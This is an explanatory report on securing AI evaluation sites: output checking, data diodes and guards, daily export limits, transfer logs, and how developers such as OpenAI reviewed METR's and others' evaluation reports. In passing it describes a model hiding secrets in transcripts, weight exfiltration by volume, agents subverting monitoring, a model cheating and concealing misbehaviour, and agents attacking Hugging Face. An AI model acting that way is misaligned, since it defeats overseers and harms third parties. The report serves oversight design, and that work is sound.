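An AI test site can easily adopt most of an enclave's procedure, including two checkers, written reasons, deadlines and a record of decisions. The statistical tests are useful only when the figures describe people, firms or products that need protection.

If an evaluator interviews a team and reports that three of its four engineers doubted a safety claim, their manager can probably guess who they were. Requiring a minimum number of people behind each reported figure protects these employees. But tasks don't need privacy, so a score of one out of three on some type of hacking task isn't dangerous just because the count is small. A developer that applied a minimum of ten to every table would remove useful task results without protecting anyone.

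No counting rule works for transcripts, because one line containing a password is a leak however many harmless lines surround it. The most similar material in an enclave is qualitative data such as interviews, and Green and colleagues found few guidelines for checking it. They advise enclaves that accept such material to train their staff and write their own guidance. They also recommend refusing unrestricted log files, which mix code, rough work and results, and asking researchers to submit the code and the clean results separately.

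Evaluators could do the same by extracting the passages that support a finding. Software can search these for known passwords and the names of internal servers, but a person has to check for descriptions of secret training methods. Checking by hand takes a long time. If each of the 40 transcripts in the invented package were 50 pages long, each of the two checkers would have to read 2,000 pages.

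Prompts can be just as difficult, even though they are short. A single sentence that gets past a model's safeguards may work for anyone who copies it. The evaluator may also need to keep test questions secret, because developers might train later models on them once they are public, and the test would then measure memorization. The evaluator therefore needs a say in what the developer takes away from the site.

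Trained models are the hardest results to check. Suppose an evaluator uses a developer's internal logs to train a small model that detects deception, and wants to take it out of the secure environment. Such a model can retain individual records from its training data. According to Green and colleagues, specialists can recognise models that are definitely safe or definitely unsafe, but most fall in between. The risk also depends on how people will use the model, because someone who can query it without limit can extract more than someone whose queries are limited and monitored. Researchers should talk to a specialist before training. The simplest solution is to leave the model in the environment and publish its accuracy.

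Enclave checkers also assume that nobody has hidden information in the files, which is reasonable when vetted researchers wrote them. But an AI model writes most of a transcript, and the evaluator may be testing whether that model deceives people. If the model had access to a secret, it might hide it in ordinary-looking text, and a checker looking for accidental disclosures would probably miss it. For the riskiest tests, the evaluator should take out a summary in its own words and leave the raw text in the enclave.

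### Evaluation inside a hardware enclave

In computing, "secure enclave" can also mean a protected part of a computer's hardware that runs a program without letting the machine's owner see the data inside. A developer could load its model and an evaluator could load its test questions without either seeing the other's material. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, has piloted AI evaluation in secure enclaves.

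The two sides can inspect and approve the program before it runs, including the part that determines what it releases. They might agree, for example, that it will release only the number of tasks solved. Because they agree on this before anyone knows the score, the developer can't change its mind if the score is poor.

This works best for item (a), the overall score. If only a number comes out, the evaluator can't read the transcripts to see whether the model cheated, misunderstood a question or realised it was being tested. The evaluator also can't follow up on something unexpected without asking the developer to approve another program. If the two sides run many slightly different programs, someone still has to check that subtracting one result from another doesn't reveal a secret.

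## Carrying files out of an isolated network

An isolated network has no connection for sending out an approved result. A person can copy the file onto a disc or drive and carry it to a machine outside, or the site can install a cross-domain solution, which is hardware and software that passes data between networks of different security levels under fixed rules. Either way, the checker first has to deal with any data in the file that doesn't appear on the screen.

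### What a file holds besides the page

Suppose the evaluator has merged the narrow task categories in item (b), the table of hacking scores in the invented release package. The checker opens the spreadsheet, sees only the broad categories and approves it. But the original scores are still on a hidden sheet, which anyone who downloads the file can open.

Government Security's *How to Publish Information Safely*, a checklist for UK officials, lists where to find such leftovers. It covers personal data, but a developer's secrets can end up in the same places.

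| File type | What the checker has to find and remove |
|---|---|
| Spreadsheet | Hidden rows, columns and sheets, data behind charts and pivot tables, formulas that link to other files |
| Word-processor document | Comments, earlier versions, data behind charts, names in the title or filename |
| Presentation | Presenter notes, data behind charts |
| Image or video | Data that the camera attached, people's faces |
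| Email | Anything in the attachments |

All of these can also carry metadata, information about the file itself such as who wrote it and when. A file much larger than its visible contents is a warning sign. Redactions also need checking, because a black box drawn over a sentence may leave the sentence in the file.

The simplest remedy is to convert the file to a plainer format. A table can be saved as a CSV file, which is text with commas between the values and has no place for comments, formulas or a second sheet. Hidden columns may survive the conversion, but as ordinary text that the checker can see. The checker should therefore read the file after converting it, because if someone converts it after approval, nobody has read the version that leaves the network.

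### Carrying a disc out by hand

US defence contractors sometimes need to take an unclassified file off a classified system. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees their security, calls the procedure "assured file transfer". An appendix to the Defense Security Service's *DSS Assessment and Authorization Process Manual* (2018), issued under the agency's former name, covers it. An AI test site could build its own procedure from DCSA's *Data Transfer Agent (DTA) Authorization Form* (2020) and Australia's government rules, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Data transfers* (2026):

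1. The site appoints a transfer agent. On DCSA's form, a manager requests the appointment, the agent confirms having had training, and a security officer certifies that the agent knows what is classified.
2. The evaluator converts the file to a plain format. DCSA's form lists plain text, web pages (HTML) and three image formats, but no spreadsheets, word-processor documents or PDFs. Web pages and images can still contain things that don't appear on screen, so the agent has to inspect those as well.
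3. The agent searches the text for security markings and keywords. At an AI company, the keywords would include project code names, server names and known passwords. The agent then reads the whole file, because a search finds only the words that someone thought to list.
4. A second person reviews the file and signs it digitally. The Australian rules require an authorised reviewer's signature on anything that leaves a secret or top secret system. If anyone changes the file afterwards, the signature no longer matches.
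5. The agent checks the signature and copies the file onto a new disc, preferably a write-once one. A used drive may hold traces of deleted files, and someone could add files to a rewritable one on the way out.
6. The agent logs who authorised the transfer, what moved, from where to where, when, why and how.

Until someone completes the procedure, DCSA treats a disc from a classified system as if it held the most sensitive data on that system. At an AI test site with the same rule, a disc with one sentence on it would get the same protection as a disc full of model weights. The rule is sensible, since nobody can tell the two discs apart by looking, but it makes even a short text slow to release.

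An AI company that adapts DCSA's form should delete the phrase "only when absolutely necessary" from the manager's promise about when staff will perform transfers. The phrase suits a weapons contractor, which has little reason to take files off a classified system. But an outside evaluation exists to produce findings for people elsewhere, and the phrase could lead a nervous agent to refuse to transfer almost any of them. The form is a template, so sites can edit it.

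### How a cross-domain solution works

A cross-domain solution automates much of this work. One common component is a one-way link, or data diode, which is hardware that carries data in only one direction. For example, an optical fibre can have a light source at one end and a sensor at the other. If the link points outward, an intruder on the internet can't send commands in through it. A misbehaving agent inside can't use it to log in to an outside server either, because it would never receive a reply.

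However, a diode doesn't inspect what it carries. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)* warns that a diode "solely ensures data directionality". An outward link with no other controls would carry the model's weights as readily as a table of scores.

Another component, called a guard, controls what may cross. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) recommends blocking everything by default and passing only data that fits predefined rules. For a score file, the rules might allow only a category from an agreed list and a whole number from 0 to 100. The guard would then reject a file with an extra column, whatever the column contained. NCSC recommends format checks of this kind for industrial systems, and also recommends decoding and checking any encoded data in a field.

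Formatted reports are too varied for such strict rules, so some products rebuild them instead. Software extracts the text and images it recognises and writes them into a new file, leaving out the hidden sheets and old comments. But an attacker can design a file to exploit a bug in the software that reads it. Glasswall's *Boost your Hardsec deployments with turbocharged, zero-trust CDR file protection*, a vendor page, describes having separate hardware verify the new file to guard against this. An AI test site should take the risk seriously, because the model under test writes most of each transcript and may be good at finding such bugs.

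Rebuilding a file keeps its visible text, including any password on page 30 of a transcript. The Australian Signals Directorate says there are effectively unlimited ways to hide data inside valid data. A cross-domain solution that handles complex files can therefore reduce leaks but is unlikely to stop them completely. Searching for forbidden words won't stop someone deliberately trying to get data out.

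### What the US and UK authorities ask for

NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53. It sets minimum requirements for federal systems, and private developers can adopt it voluntarily. Control AC-4 covers the flow of information between systems. Its enhancements, which Open Security Architecture reproduces, include limits on embedding one type of data in another, flow control based on metadata, hardware that allows only one-way flow, content filters and human review.

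AC-4 leaves the organisation to fill in much of the content, such as which filters to use and which transfers need a human reviewer. A developer's statement that it follows AC-4 therefore means little until the evaluator has seen the completed version.

The organisation also chooses whether to block, strip, modify or quarantine data that a filter fails to process. Stripping is a reasonable way to handle a suspicious attachment, but if software strips a row from a results table, the evaluator may publish an altered table. For findings, the site should block the whole file and tell the evaluator which rule the file broke.

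According to the discussion accompanying AC-4 (STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*), information owners provide guidance when a transfer might break the rules. In an embedded assessment, the developer owns most of the information, so the contract should limit the developer's guidance to what counts as protected.

For classified networks, the US government has a stricter programme called Raise the Bar. According to the National Security Agency (NSA) page *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, it applies to every cross-domain solution that protects US classified information and to those sold for export, and covers everything from design to daily use. The NSA keeps the detailed standards on a government network. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a US Defense Department presentation (Adam, 2024), says the agency updates the requirements every year and that new products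 need laboratory testing. *How to Meet NCDSMO Requirements for Zero-Trust Hardware-enforced Security*, a vendor talk by Coleman, Walker and Campbell, says the latest version requires hardware to separate the networks.

An evaluator without access to that government network can't check a developer's equipment against the standards, but it can ask whether the equipment is on the NSA's list of compliant products, which *Birds of a Feather* (Bachicha, 2022) mentions.

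In April 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published new guidance with six design principles, and it no longer recommends its earlier principles for new systems (Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026)). It is also retiring its older design patterns and will replace them over time (Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*). Those patterns kept imports and exports on separate paths and used one-way hardware for each, according to a brochure from the vendor Everfox, *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024).

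NCSC's new guidance, *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), describes cross domain as a way to understand and reduce the risks in an organisation's data flows, rather than as a single appliance between two networks. An AI test site can apply this approach without waiting for the new patterns. It should list what has to leave, such as scores, tables and transcripts, and then choose controls for each.

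### How much can leave in a day

A site can also limit how much data leaves each day. If a model has one trillion parameters stored at one byte each, its weights fill one million megabytes. At a limit of 10 megabytes a day, moving them all out would take 100,000 days, or about 274 years.

| Daily limit | Time for one trillion bytes to leave |
|---|---|
| 10 megabytes | 274 years |
| 100 megabytes | 27 years |
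| 1 gigabyte | 2.7 years |
| 10 gigabytes | 100 days |

A thief could shorten these times by storing each parameter less precisely. At half a byte per parameter, the first figure falls to 137 years, so a limit of 10 megabytes still leaves a large margin. With a limit of 10 gigabytes, however, the thief could copy out all the weights within a four-month assessment.

The low limit would rarely hinder an evaluator. The 40 transcripts in the invented package, at 50 pages each and about 3,000 characters a page, come to roughly 6 megabytes of plain text, which would fit within one day's allowance.

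The limit has to apply to the total amount of data leaving the site. Tenable's *AC 4(8)*, which reproduces NIST's explanation of filters, mentions checks on maximum file length. Those checks alone wouldn't protect the weights, since someone could split them into many small files.

A volume limit also doesn't stop small secrets from getting out. A 32-byte encryption key fits in any file, and 10 megabytes can hold 312,500 of them. A password or a sentence that gets past a model's safeguards is just as short. Small models can also fit within the limit. A deception detector with five million parameters, at one byte each, would use half the daily allowance.

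Fixed formats and rounding help keep small secrets from leaving in a file by limiting how much data the file can hold. A 32-byte key contains 256 bits. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 has 101 possible values, which is less than 7 bits, so a fixed form with ten such scores holds less than 70 bits, too little for the key. More decimal places would let the form hold more data without helping readers, because a test with 100 tasks can only produce whole percentages.

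A transcript or written explanation can't follow such a strict format, so a person still has to read it. For the riskiest tests, only the evaluator's own summary should leave the network.

### Choosing a route for each item

| | By hand | Cross-domain solution |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Mostly the time of the agent and the second reviewer | Equipment, testing, regular patches and specialist staff |
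| Delay | Hours or days for each package | Short for a format the rules already cover, longer for a new one |
| Typical failure | A reader misses a line, or the agent copies the wrong file | The rules are wrong or out of date, or a secret fits the permitted format |

Adam says that building a new cross-domain solution takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars. Buying an existing product is usually faster and cheaper, and often requires only new rules. He also warns that a cross-domain solution needs maintenance for as long as it is in use and is a high-value target for attackers.

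Manual transfer has its own drawbacks. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs US military networks, got approval in 2025 to move software through a cross-domain solution. DISA (2025) called the old routine of burning CDs "cumbersome". Adam lists leaks and malware from removable media among the reasons to replace that routine.

For a single six-week assessment, carrying discs is probably the better choice. A cross-domain solution makes more sense at a government institute or a large developer that tests many models and releases the same kinds of results each time.

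If a site has both, the overall score (a) and the table by category (b) suit the cross-domain solution because they fit a fixed form. The share of agent activity monitored (f) also suits it if the evaluator picks a range from a list. The training compute figure (g) can also go through it if a conclusion depends on that figure.

The transcripts (c) need a human reader, so someone should carry them out by hand. The working exploit (d) should leave only on a disc for the maker of the vulnerable software, since a guard that lets attack code through is badly configured. For the monitoring flaw (e), the evaluator can use a form to report immediately that they found a serious flaw. Someone can carry the description out by hand after the repair.

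The two sides can set a fixed format before the test for item (h), the conclusion that the developer's risk claim is unsupported, instead of leaving it as free text. For each risk claim, the form would offer "supported", "unsupported" and "could not assess". The guard could then pass the evaluator's choice automatically, in minutes, without approval from any employee of the developer. Someone would still have to read the explanation for the choice.

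An evaluator could also remember item (h) and write it down outside, if the contract allows that.

### Files that wait in the queue

A finding can be released too late to be useful even if nobody refuses to release it. Under the Australian rules, a file that fails a check stays in quarantine until someone reviews it and approves or rejects it. The rules set no deadline for this, so if an AI company adopted them, its staff could leave an unwelcome finding in quarantine indefinitely.

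The transfer log in those rules wouldn't reveal this. It records imports and exports, so a file that never left doesn't appear in it. The site also needs a log of requests, with an entry from the moment the evaluator submits a file. Suppose such a log shows the following, for a model that launched on 16 March:

| File | Length | Submitted | First opened | Left the site | Reason for the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
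| Overall score (a) | 1 page | 2 March | 2 March | 3 March | None needed |
| Selected transcripts (c) | 60 pages | 2 March | 3 March | 9 March | Agent removed two passwords |
| Explanation of why the risk claim is unsupported (h) | 1 page | 2 March | 19 March | 24 March | None given |

Nobody refused the third file, but it came out eight days after the launch. It sat unopened for 17 days, while 60 pages of transcripts went through in a week. There could be an innocent explanation, such as a missing description or an agent on holiday, and one slow file doesn't prove that anyone meant to suppress it. But the log lets the evaluator ask about the 17-day wait while the answer can still make a difference. If the log didn't record when someone first opened the file, the developer could say that the page needed three weeks of careful checking.

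The log should record each change in a file's status, who has the file, and the reason for any wait. It should include files that are still waiting and those the site rejected. The evaluator should get a numbered receipt for every submission and its own copy of the log. NCSC's *Reducing data exfiltration by malicious insiders* advises organisations to consider who can access and edit their audit logs, so that insiders can't tamper with them. At an AI company, managers may have a motive to alter this log.

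The Australian rules call for a full check of secret systems' transfer logs at least monthly, which is too slow for a six-week assessment. A daily automatic alert would be better. It would refer any file that has waited more than, say, three working days to a named senior person, who would have to release it, reject it with a reason or set a new date. The contract could also let the evaluator publish how many files it submitted, how long they typically waited and how many were still inside the network on launch day. These totals would rarely reveal anything about the model.

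## The developer's review of the draft report

After the files leave the secure environment, the evaluator writes the report, and the developer usually reads it before publication. How much the developer can change depends on the contract. But even an evaluator with a weak contract can ask for a review that keeps a written record of every request and change.

### Requests, answers and a log

An orderly review goes like this:

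1. The evaluator numbers the paragraphs, keeps an unaltered copy of the draft and sends it to one named person at the developer, with a deadline.
2. The developer returns a single list of requests. Each one identifies a passage, proposes a change and states a ground: the passage reveals confidential information, would help an attacker, or is wrong. Anything else, such as a complaint about tone, counts as a comment.
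3. The evaluator answers each request in writing. If a deletion would go further than the stated ground requires, the evaluator offers narrower wording.
4. The evaluator logs every change, including those it made after a phone call or agreed with completely.
5. The developer sees the final text once more, only to check that the new wording doesn't reveal anything new.

How much power the developer has over a passage depends on why the developer objects to it. If the passage reveals something on the contract's list of protected information, the evaluator has to remove or reword it. If the developer says that a passage is wrong, the evaluator has to check it but decides whether to change it. Comments about tone are only advice.

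Suppose the developer in the invented example sends back five requests:

| Request | Ground | Evaluator's answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't give the exact share of agent activity monitored | Security | Accepted until the developer closes the gaps | "60 per cent" becomes "50 to 75 per cent" |
| Delete the training compute figure | Trade secret | Accepted, since no conclusion depends on it | Deleted |
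| Mention a second monitor that the draft overlooks | Error | Accepted after the evaluator has seen its logs | One sentence added |
| Call the risk claim "not yet fully supported" instead of "unsupported" | None | Refused | None |
| Move that conclusion from the summary to page 30 | None | Refused | None |

The last two requests wouldn't remove any evidence, but they could help the developer more than the first three. "Not yet fully supported" suggests that the claim is partly supported and that the rest of the proof is coming. Most readers also never get to page 30. The log should therefore cover changes to emphasis and tone as well as deletions.

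### Approval on an informal understanding

METR publishes notes on how developers reviewed its drafts, so readers can compare its reports with this procedure. OpenAI had the right to approve the text of several of those reports.

In October 2025, METR published a review of the method OpenAI used to test the safety of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI had trained copies of the model further to see whether a malicious user could make it exceed the company's danger thresholds for biology, chemistry or hacking. METR could recommend further tests, or better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities, but only if they were relevant to catastrophic risk and OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days. It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it adopted nine. METR's scope excluded the question of whether OpenAI should release the weights, so the draft contained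 no opinion on that question that OpenAI could dispute.

METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish, and it made one material change as a result. It had recommended that OpenAI give clear criteria for rating a model's dangerous capabilities as "High". In its draft, METR discussed OpenAI's response to this recommendation and mentioned differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier version. OpenAI considers pre-release drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the mention. METR did so and reported the removal in a footnote.

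This is close to how a review should work, because OpenAI objected to one passage for a stated reason and METR told its readers. The reason is debatable. OpenAI had supplied the earlier version in confidence, but it is hard to see what a competitor would gain from knowing how a paper on safety testing had changed. Readers lost some evidence on the subject METR still criticized most, but METR kept the criticism. It wrote that OpenAI had not published its criteria, and that the company claimed to have "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but would not share them.

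METR says its report on GPT-5 went through a similar review, and that METR didn't change the conclusions or takeaways of either text afterwards.

In June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought (its unedited written reasoning). It tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. METR concluded from the long-term trend, and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model's abilities were not significantly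 beyond the state of the art.

METR could freely publish anything that depended only on information that had since become public, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. So METR may well have needed permission to publish the judgement it wanted readers to accept, though probably not for the figures it told them not to rely on.

METR says OpenAI didn't use this power. The two had an informal understanding that the reviewers were checking for confidential information and intellectual property, and METR didn't change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review. The published text is unflattering in places, since it mentions that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour. But the main conclusions suited OpenAI, so the review barely tested whether the company would keep to the understanding. METR didn't think the model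 had reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, and it saw OpenAI's detection of the misbehaviour as a reassuring sign about the company's monitoring.

### Four companies with a silent way out

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally could start operating without human knowledge or permission. None of the four companies had the right to approve the public text.

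Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including raw chains of thought, and told METR how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. A week before planned publication, METR sent the companies a draft to notify them, without asking for their approval. It then made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

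Clearing the facts first makes it harder for a company to use its power over them to bargain over wording. But a cautious company may clear fewer facts, because it doesn't yet know what METR will write about them.

The companies also had a much stronger power, which was to leave the pilot without METR disclosing it. Each company kept this power until it approved the first piece of non-public information about itself. A company that disliked its private report could therefore have withdrawn, and the public report would have covered the other three companies without mentioning the fourth. Readers also can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.

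Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information. METR noted a redaction only when it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that companies removed some interesting details that supported its key claims, and that the text does not mark where this happened.

### Changes to emphasis and tone

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate how the agents had behaved. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they were originally going to spend two days on OpenAI's premises at the end of July. In their first report to the company, they raised questions about how it had put together the datasets, and OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August to clarify this. They noted in their second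 report that the data was incomplete, so OpenAI invited them for another two days and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. By the end, they had about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted.

A draft can therefore get the evaluator more evidence, if it states plainly what is missing and the developer wants a better report.

OpenAI still set the scope, asking seven specific questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents from training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned remedies.

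The researchers had secured the right to describe the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI limited them to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although their private report contained more than 100. The researchers paraphrased some of the others, using curly brackets to distinguish the paraphrases from quotations. OpenAI also removed some numbers and part of one agent's name.

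A quota like this doesn't fit the procedure well, because it isn't a reason to withhold any particular passage. Another 70 excerpts would probably have been too few to help a competitor train an imitation. A quota does less damage if the evaluator chooses which passages to keep.

OpenAI also gave feedback unrelated to redaction. In response, the researchers made corrections and edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone.

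Some of this review was probably useful, because people who know the systems can catch mistakes in the analysis. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt wrote on X that the researchers relied heavily on AI agents because they had so much material to analyse, and that the results were often wrong or missing key details. The researchers also made mistakes themselves. Until their third visit, they thought a term in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a project, when it was an agent's name.

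But a correction is different from a change of emphasis, and Wijk and colleagues mention both in a single sentence. An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI helped them clarify a confusing paragraph or persuaded them to soften a warning. The log in the procedure above would show which happened. If the full log is too sensitive to publish, the evaluator could at least publish how many requests of each kind it received and accepted.

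OpenAI also wrote its own report on the incident, partly informed by the researchers' work. The researchers didn't see that report before publication and had no mandate to confirm its claims.

### A long private report and a short public one

METR and Redwood's pilot on OpenAI's monitoring overlapped with the Hugging Face investigation. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes access to the company's codebase, internal documentation and monitor settings, and interviews with about a dozen researchers and engineers. The pilot covered the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July, without the changes OpenAI was then making.

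The 61-page report went to OpenAI's researchers and security staff. It mainly estimated how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored, item (f) in the invented package, and examined whether agents could in principle disable or subvert the monitoring. The public summary came out on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports that the pilot was not meant to give the public full transparency about the system.

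The security argument for keeping the details private weakened once OpenAI said it had patched the flaws in its production safeguards. However, METR and Redwood had not verified the patches, according to The Straits Times.

The ban on disclosing redactions is harder to defend. Removing a detail can protect a system, but telling readers that OpenAI removed a passage about coverage would hardly help an intruder. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

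### The terms of the six reports

| Report | What the developer could demand | What changed | What the evaluator told readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 2025 | Review similar to the one for gpt-oss | Not the conclusions or takeaways | That the review left these unchanged |
| gpt-oss review, October 2025 | Approval of the text, under a nondisclosure agreement | One reference to an earlier draft removed | What OpenAI asked it to remove, and why |
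| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Approval by communications and legal staff | Not the conclusions, takeaways or tone | That OpenAI could have blocked some conclusions |
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March 2026 | No approval of the public text, but redaction of non-public information and a silent exit | Supporting details removed, minor edits for accuracy | The rules, but only those redactions it thought highly relevant |
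| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | Redaction of non-public information, except the general scope and terms | Verbatim reasoning limited to 30 excerpts, some details removed, edits to emphasis and tone | That OpenAI made no other redactions important to the conclusions |
| Monitoring pilot, October 2026 | Redaction of sensitive information in the public summary | Unknown | That it could not disclose redactions on its own |

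The last two rows involve the same developer, two nonprofits and summer, but readers could learn about redactions in only one of the reports. Both teams saw very sensitive material, so sensitivity alone doesn't explain the difference. The sources don't give a reason, but my guess is that the purpose of each report mattered more. OpenAI needed a report on the attack that outsiders would believe, because the attack had harmed another company and was already public, while it could use the findings about its monitor even if nobody else read them.

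### Does informality help?

METR argues that developers should be able to share technical details with outsiders without those details being passed on, and that they can reasonably read drafts to catch accidental leaks. This is a good argument for a confidentiality check, but the Frontier Risk Report suggests that developers can manage without a right to block conclusions, since four of them showed METR their internal models without getting the right to approve the public text.

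METR also says it is useful to try out the methods and content of outside evaluations without the "friction" of a formal oversight relationship. Nobody had much experience with such work, and negotiating terms such as the definition of "confidential" might have taken weeks, during which the model could have launched. Contracts written too early could also have locked in bad rules. METR and the companies were able to try several arrangements in little more than a year.

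The understanding about GPT-5.6 Sol would have been easy to write down. If OpenAI's reviewers only wanted to protect confidential information, the company would have given up very little by agreeing in writing to limit them to that. By June 2026, METR had been through a similar review at least twice. An unwritten understanding can fail when the people who share it change jobs, or when a result is bad enough that someone senior reads the contract.

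The terms didn't improve steadily with experience either. OpenAI had no right to approve the Frontier Risk Report, but a few months later it had the right to approve the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. The November 2026 terms are more formal. Apollo Research may explain the conditions and limits of its work, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disputes and publication.

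METR warned that the public shouldn't treat the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as robust formal oversight or accountability. Readers can take it as a competent outside opinion that OpenAI allowed METR to publish. That opinion is useful, but OpenAI shouldn't cite the evaluation as proof that someone independent is holding the company to account.

### What good relations do to a draft

A developer can influence a report without requesting anything, because the evaluator wants to be given access again. In METR's case, money seems to matter less than access to unreleased models, which no donor can provide. METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, although it used roughly $400,000 worth of free credits for running OpenAI's models. Its *Updates* page mentions about $71 million in funding commitments over six months in 2026.

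METR acknowledges that this affected the Frontier Risk Report. It offered the silent exit partly to maintain good relations, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

Leaving out a weak and irrelevant claim is normal editing, provided that METR would also leave out one that flattered the developer. In the GPT-5.6 Sol report, METR inferred that OpenAI, having caught some misbehaviour, would probably catch worse misbehaviour too. That is plausible, and METR explained why it might stop being true for later models. But the inference is tentative and favours the developer, and readers can't know whether METR would have kept an equally tentative one against the developer.

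The missing comparisons are a greater loss. Someone deciding which company to inspect first, or whose model to buy, would want to know which of the four had the weakest safeguards. METR may have had good reasons to avoid a ranking, since the companies supplied different information. However, one reason it gives is its relationships with them. A redaction log would not show an omission like this, because the evaluator made it before sending the draft.

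The Hugging Face investigators stand by their substantive conclusions, but they disclosed that they didn't want to deter companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident. That concern is serious, and they were right to disclose it. However, the same concern can justify softening almost any report, and it seems stronger when the incident is more serious.

One reader commented under the Frontier Risk Report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluator." This was probably true in the spring. After the July attack, OpenAI also needed METR, because few people would have accepted the company's account alone. Evaluators probably have the most bargaining power just after such an incident, and should use it to get better terms in writing.

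Employees also have relationships to protect. According to thezvi, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed had been closely involved with the Hugging Face report. The stated reason was apparently some form of inappropriate information sharing in an outside safety collaboration. Even if the dismissals were justified, employees may now be more reluctant to answer an evaluator's questions or to point out a mistake that favors their employer.

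An evaluator can reduce this pressure by splitting the work. The researchers who deal with the developer could handle confidentiality requests and factual errors, while a colleague who has no contact with the developer decides on changes to emphasis and tone. That colleague should compare the final text with the first draft and ask about every conclusion that became milder. The organisation would still want future access, but the researchers who have to keep working with the developer would no longer make those decisions alone.

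### The reports nobody can read

All six cases ended in publication, so METR's notes are evidence about the reviews they describe, but they can't show how often developers block a report altogether. If an evaluator wrote ten reports and developers blocked the two worst, the public would see eight, and each could carry a true statement that the review left its conclusions unchanged.

Nothing in these sources suggests that OpenAI or anyone else blocked a METR report, but a blocked report would be hard to detect. METR's list of updates includes only what it published, so neither a blocked report nor a company that used the silent exit would appear there. Some confidentiality agreements could also prevent an evaluator from mentioning that a report existed.

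Outsiders also can't verify what METR says about the changes to published reports, because they have only the final versions. METR has disclosed unflattering facts about itself, which is a reason to believe it. But whether a change of wording alters a "takeaway" is a matter of judgement, and METR is judging changes it agreed to.

Finally, five of the six cases involve only OpenAI. The list of updates includes seven METR reviews of Anthropic's models, monitoring or risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, and their terms may have been quite different. So the six cases can't show whether OpenAI is stricter than its competitors, or whether developers treat lesser-known evaluators worse than they treat METR.

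## Government security review before publication

People who receive certain US government secrets promise to let the government check what they later write, and the promise usually binds them for life. The government can therefore have power over a report because of a form that one author signed twenty years earlier in another job, whereas a developer's power comes from a contract about that evaluation.

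### When an AI finding needs clearance

An American evaluator can normally skip prepublication review if nobody on the team has held a security clearance and the test involved no government information, though the export rules still apply.

An AI evaluation team may need government review before publishing because of one member's past access to classified information. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prepublication review* requires everyone with access to Sensitive Compartmented Information, which comes from especially sensitive intelligence sources and methods, to sign an agreement to submit certain writings for review before publishing them. That duty continues if the person later joins a nonprofit that tests AI models.

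The test itself may also involve secrets. Suppose a government laboratory checks whether a model can supply the missing steps of a classified weapon design. Even the score could be classified, because it shows how close the model comes to the secret. And evaluators who work for the government or under a defence contract may need clearance for their official reports. The Department of War's *Publication Security Review* (2021) covers the official work products of both government and the defence industry. (The Defense Department now uses that name for itself.)

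Review rules for former government employees can be broad. Suppose a co-author of the invented release package once worked on hacking operations at the CIA. The CIA's *Prepublication Classification Review Board* page tells former officers to submit anything that concerns topics on which they had access to classified information. A report on AI hacking would probably have to be submitted, even though she learned everything in it at a private company.

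A 2024 directive for all US intelligence agencies has a narrower review requirement. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Clarification of Requirement Included in Intelligence Community Directive 711*, authors needn't submit material that an informed clearance holder could not reasonably think contains or derives from classified intelligence. A score of 31 out of 100, measured on the evaluator's own tasks, should clearly be exempt. But the CIA's page still has the broader wording, so she should ask the agency before relying on the directive.

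She also has to get the government's review before the developer, or even her own colleagues, read her pages. The CIA counts showing a draft to a co-author, an editor or a family member as publication, and the directive likewise requires review before she shares covered material with anyone who isn't authorised to see classified intelligence. An older CIA regulation also required co-authored works to mark which parts the former officer wrote. If nobody had submitted a passage and its authorship was unclear, the agency could treat all of it as the officer's. The team should therefore give her separate sections and keep a record of who wrote what.

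### What reviewers may remove, and how long they take

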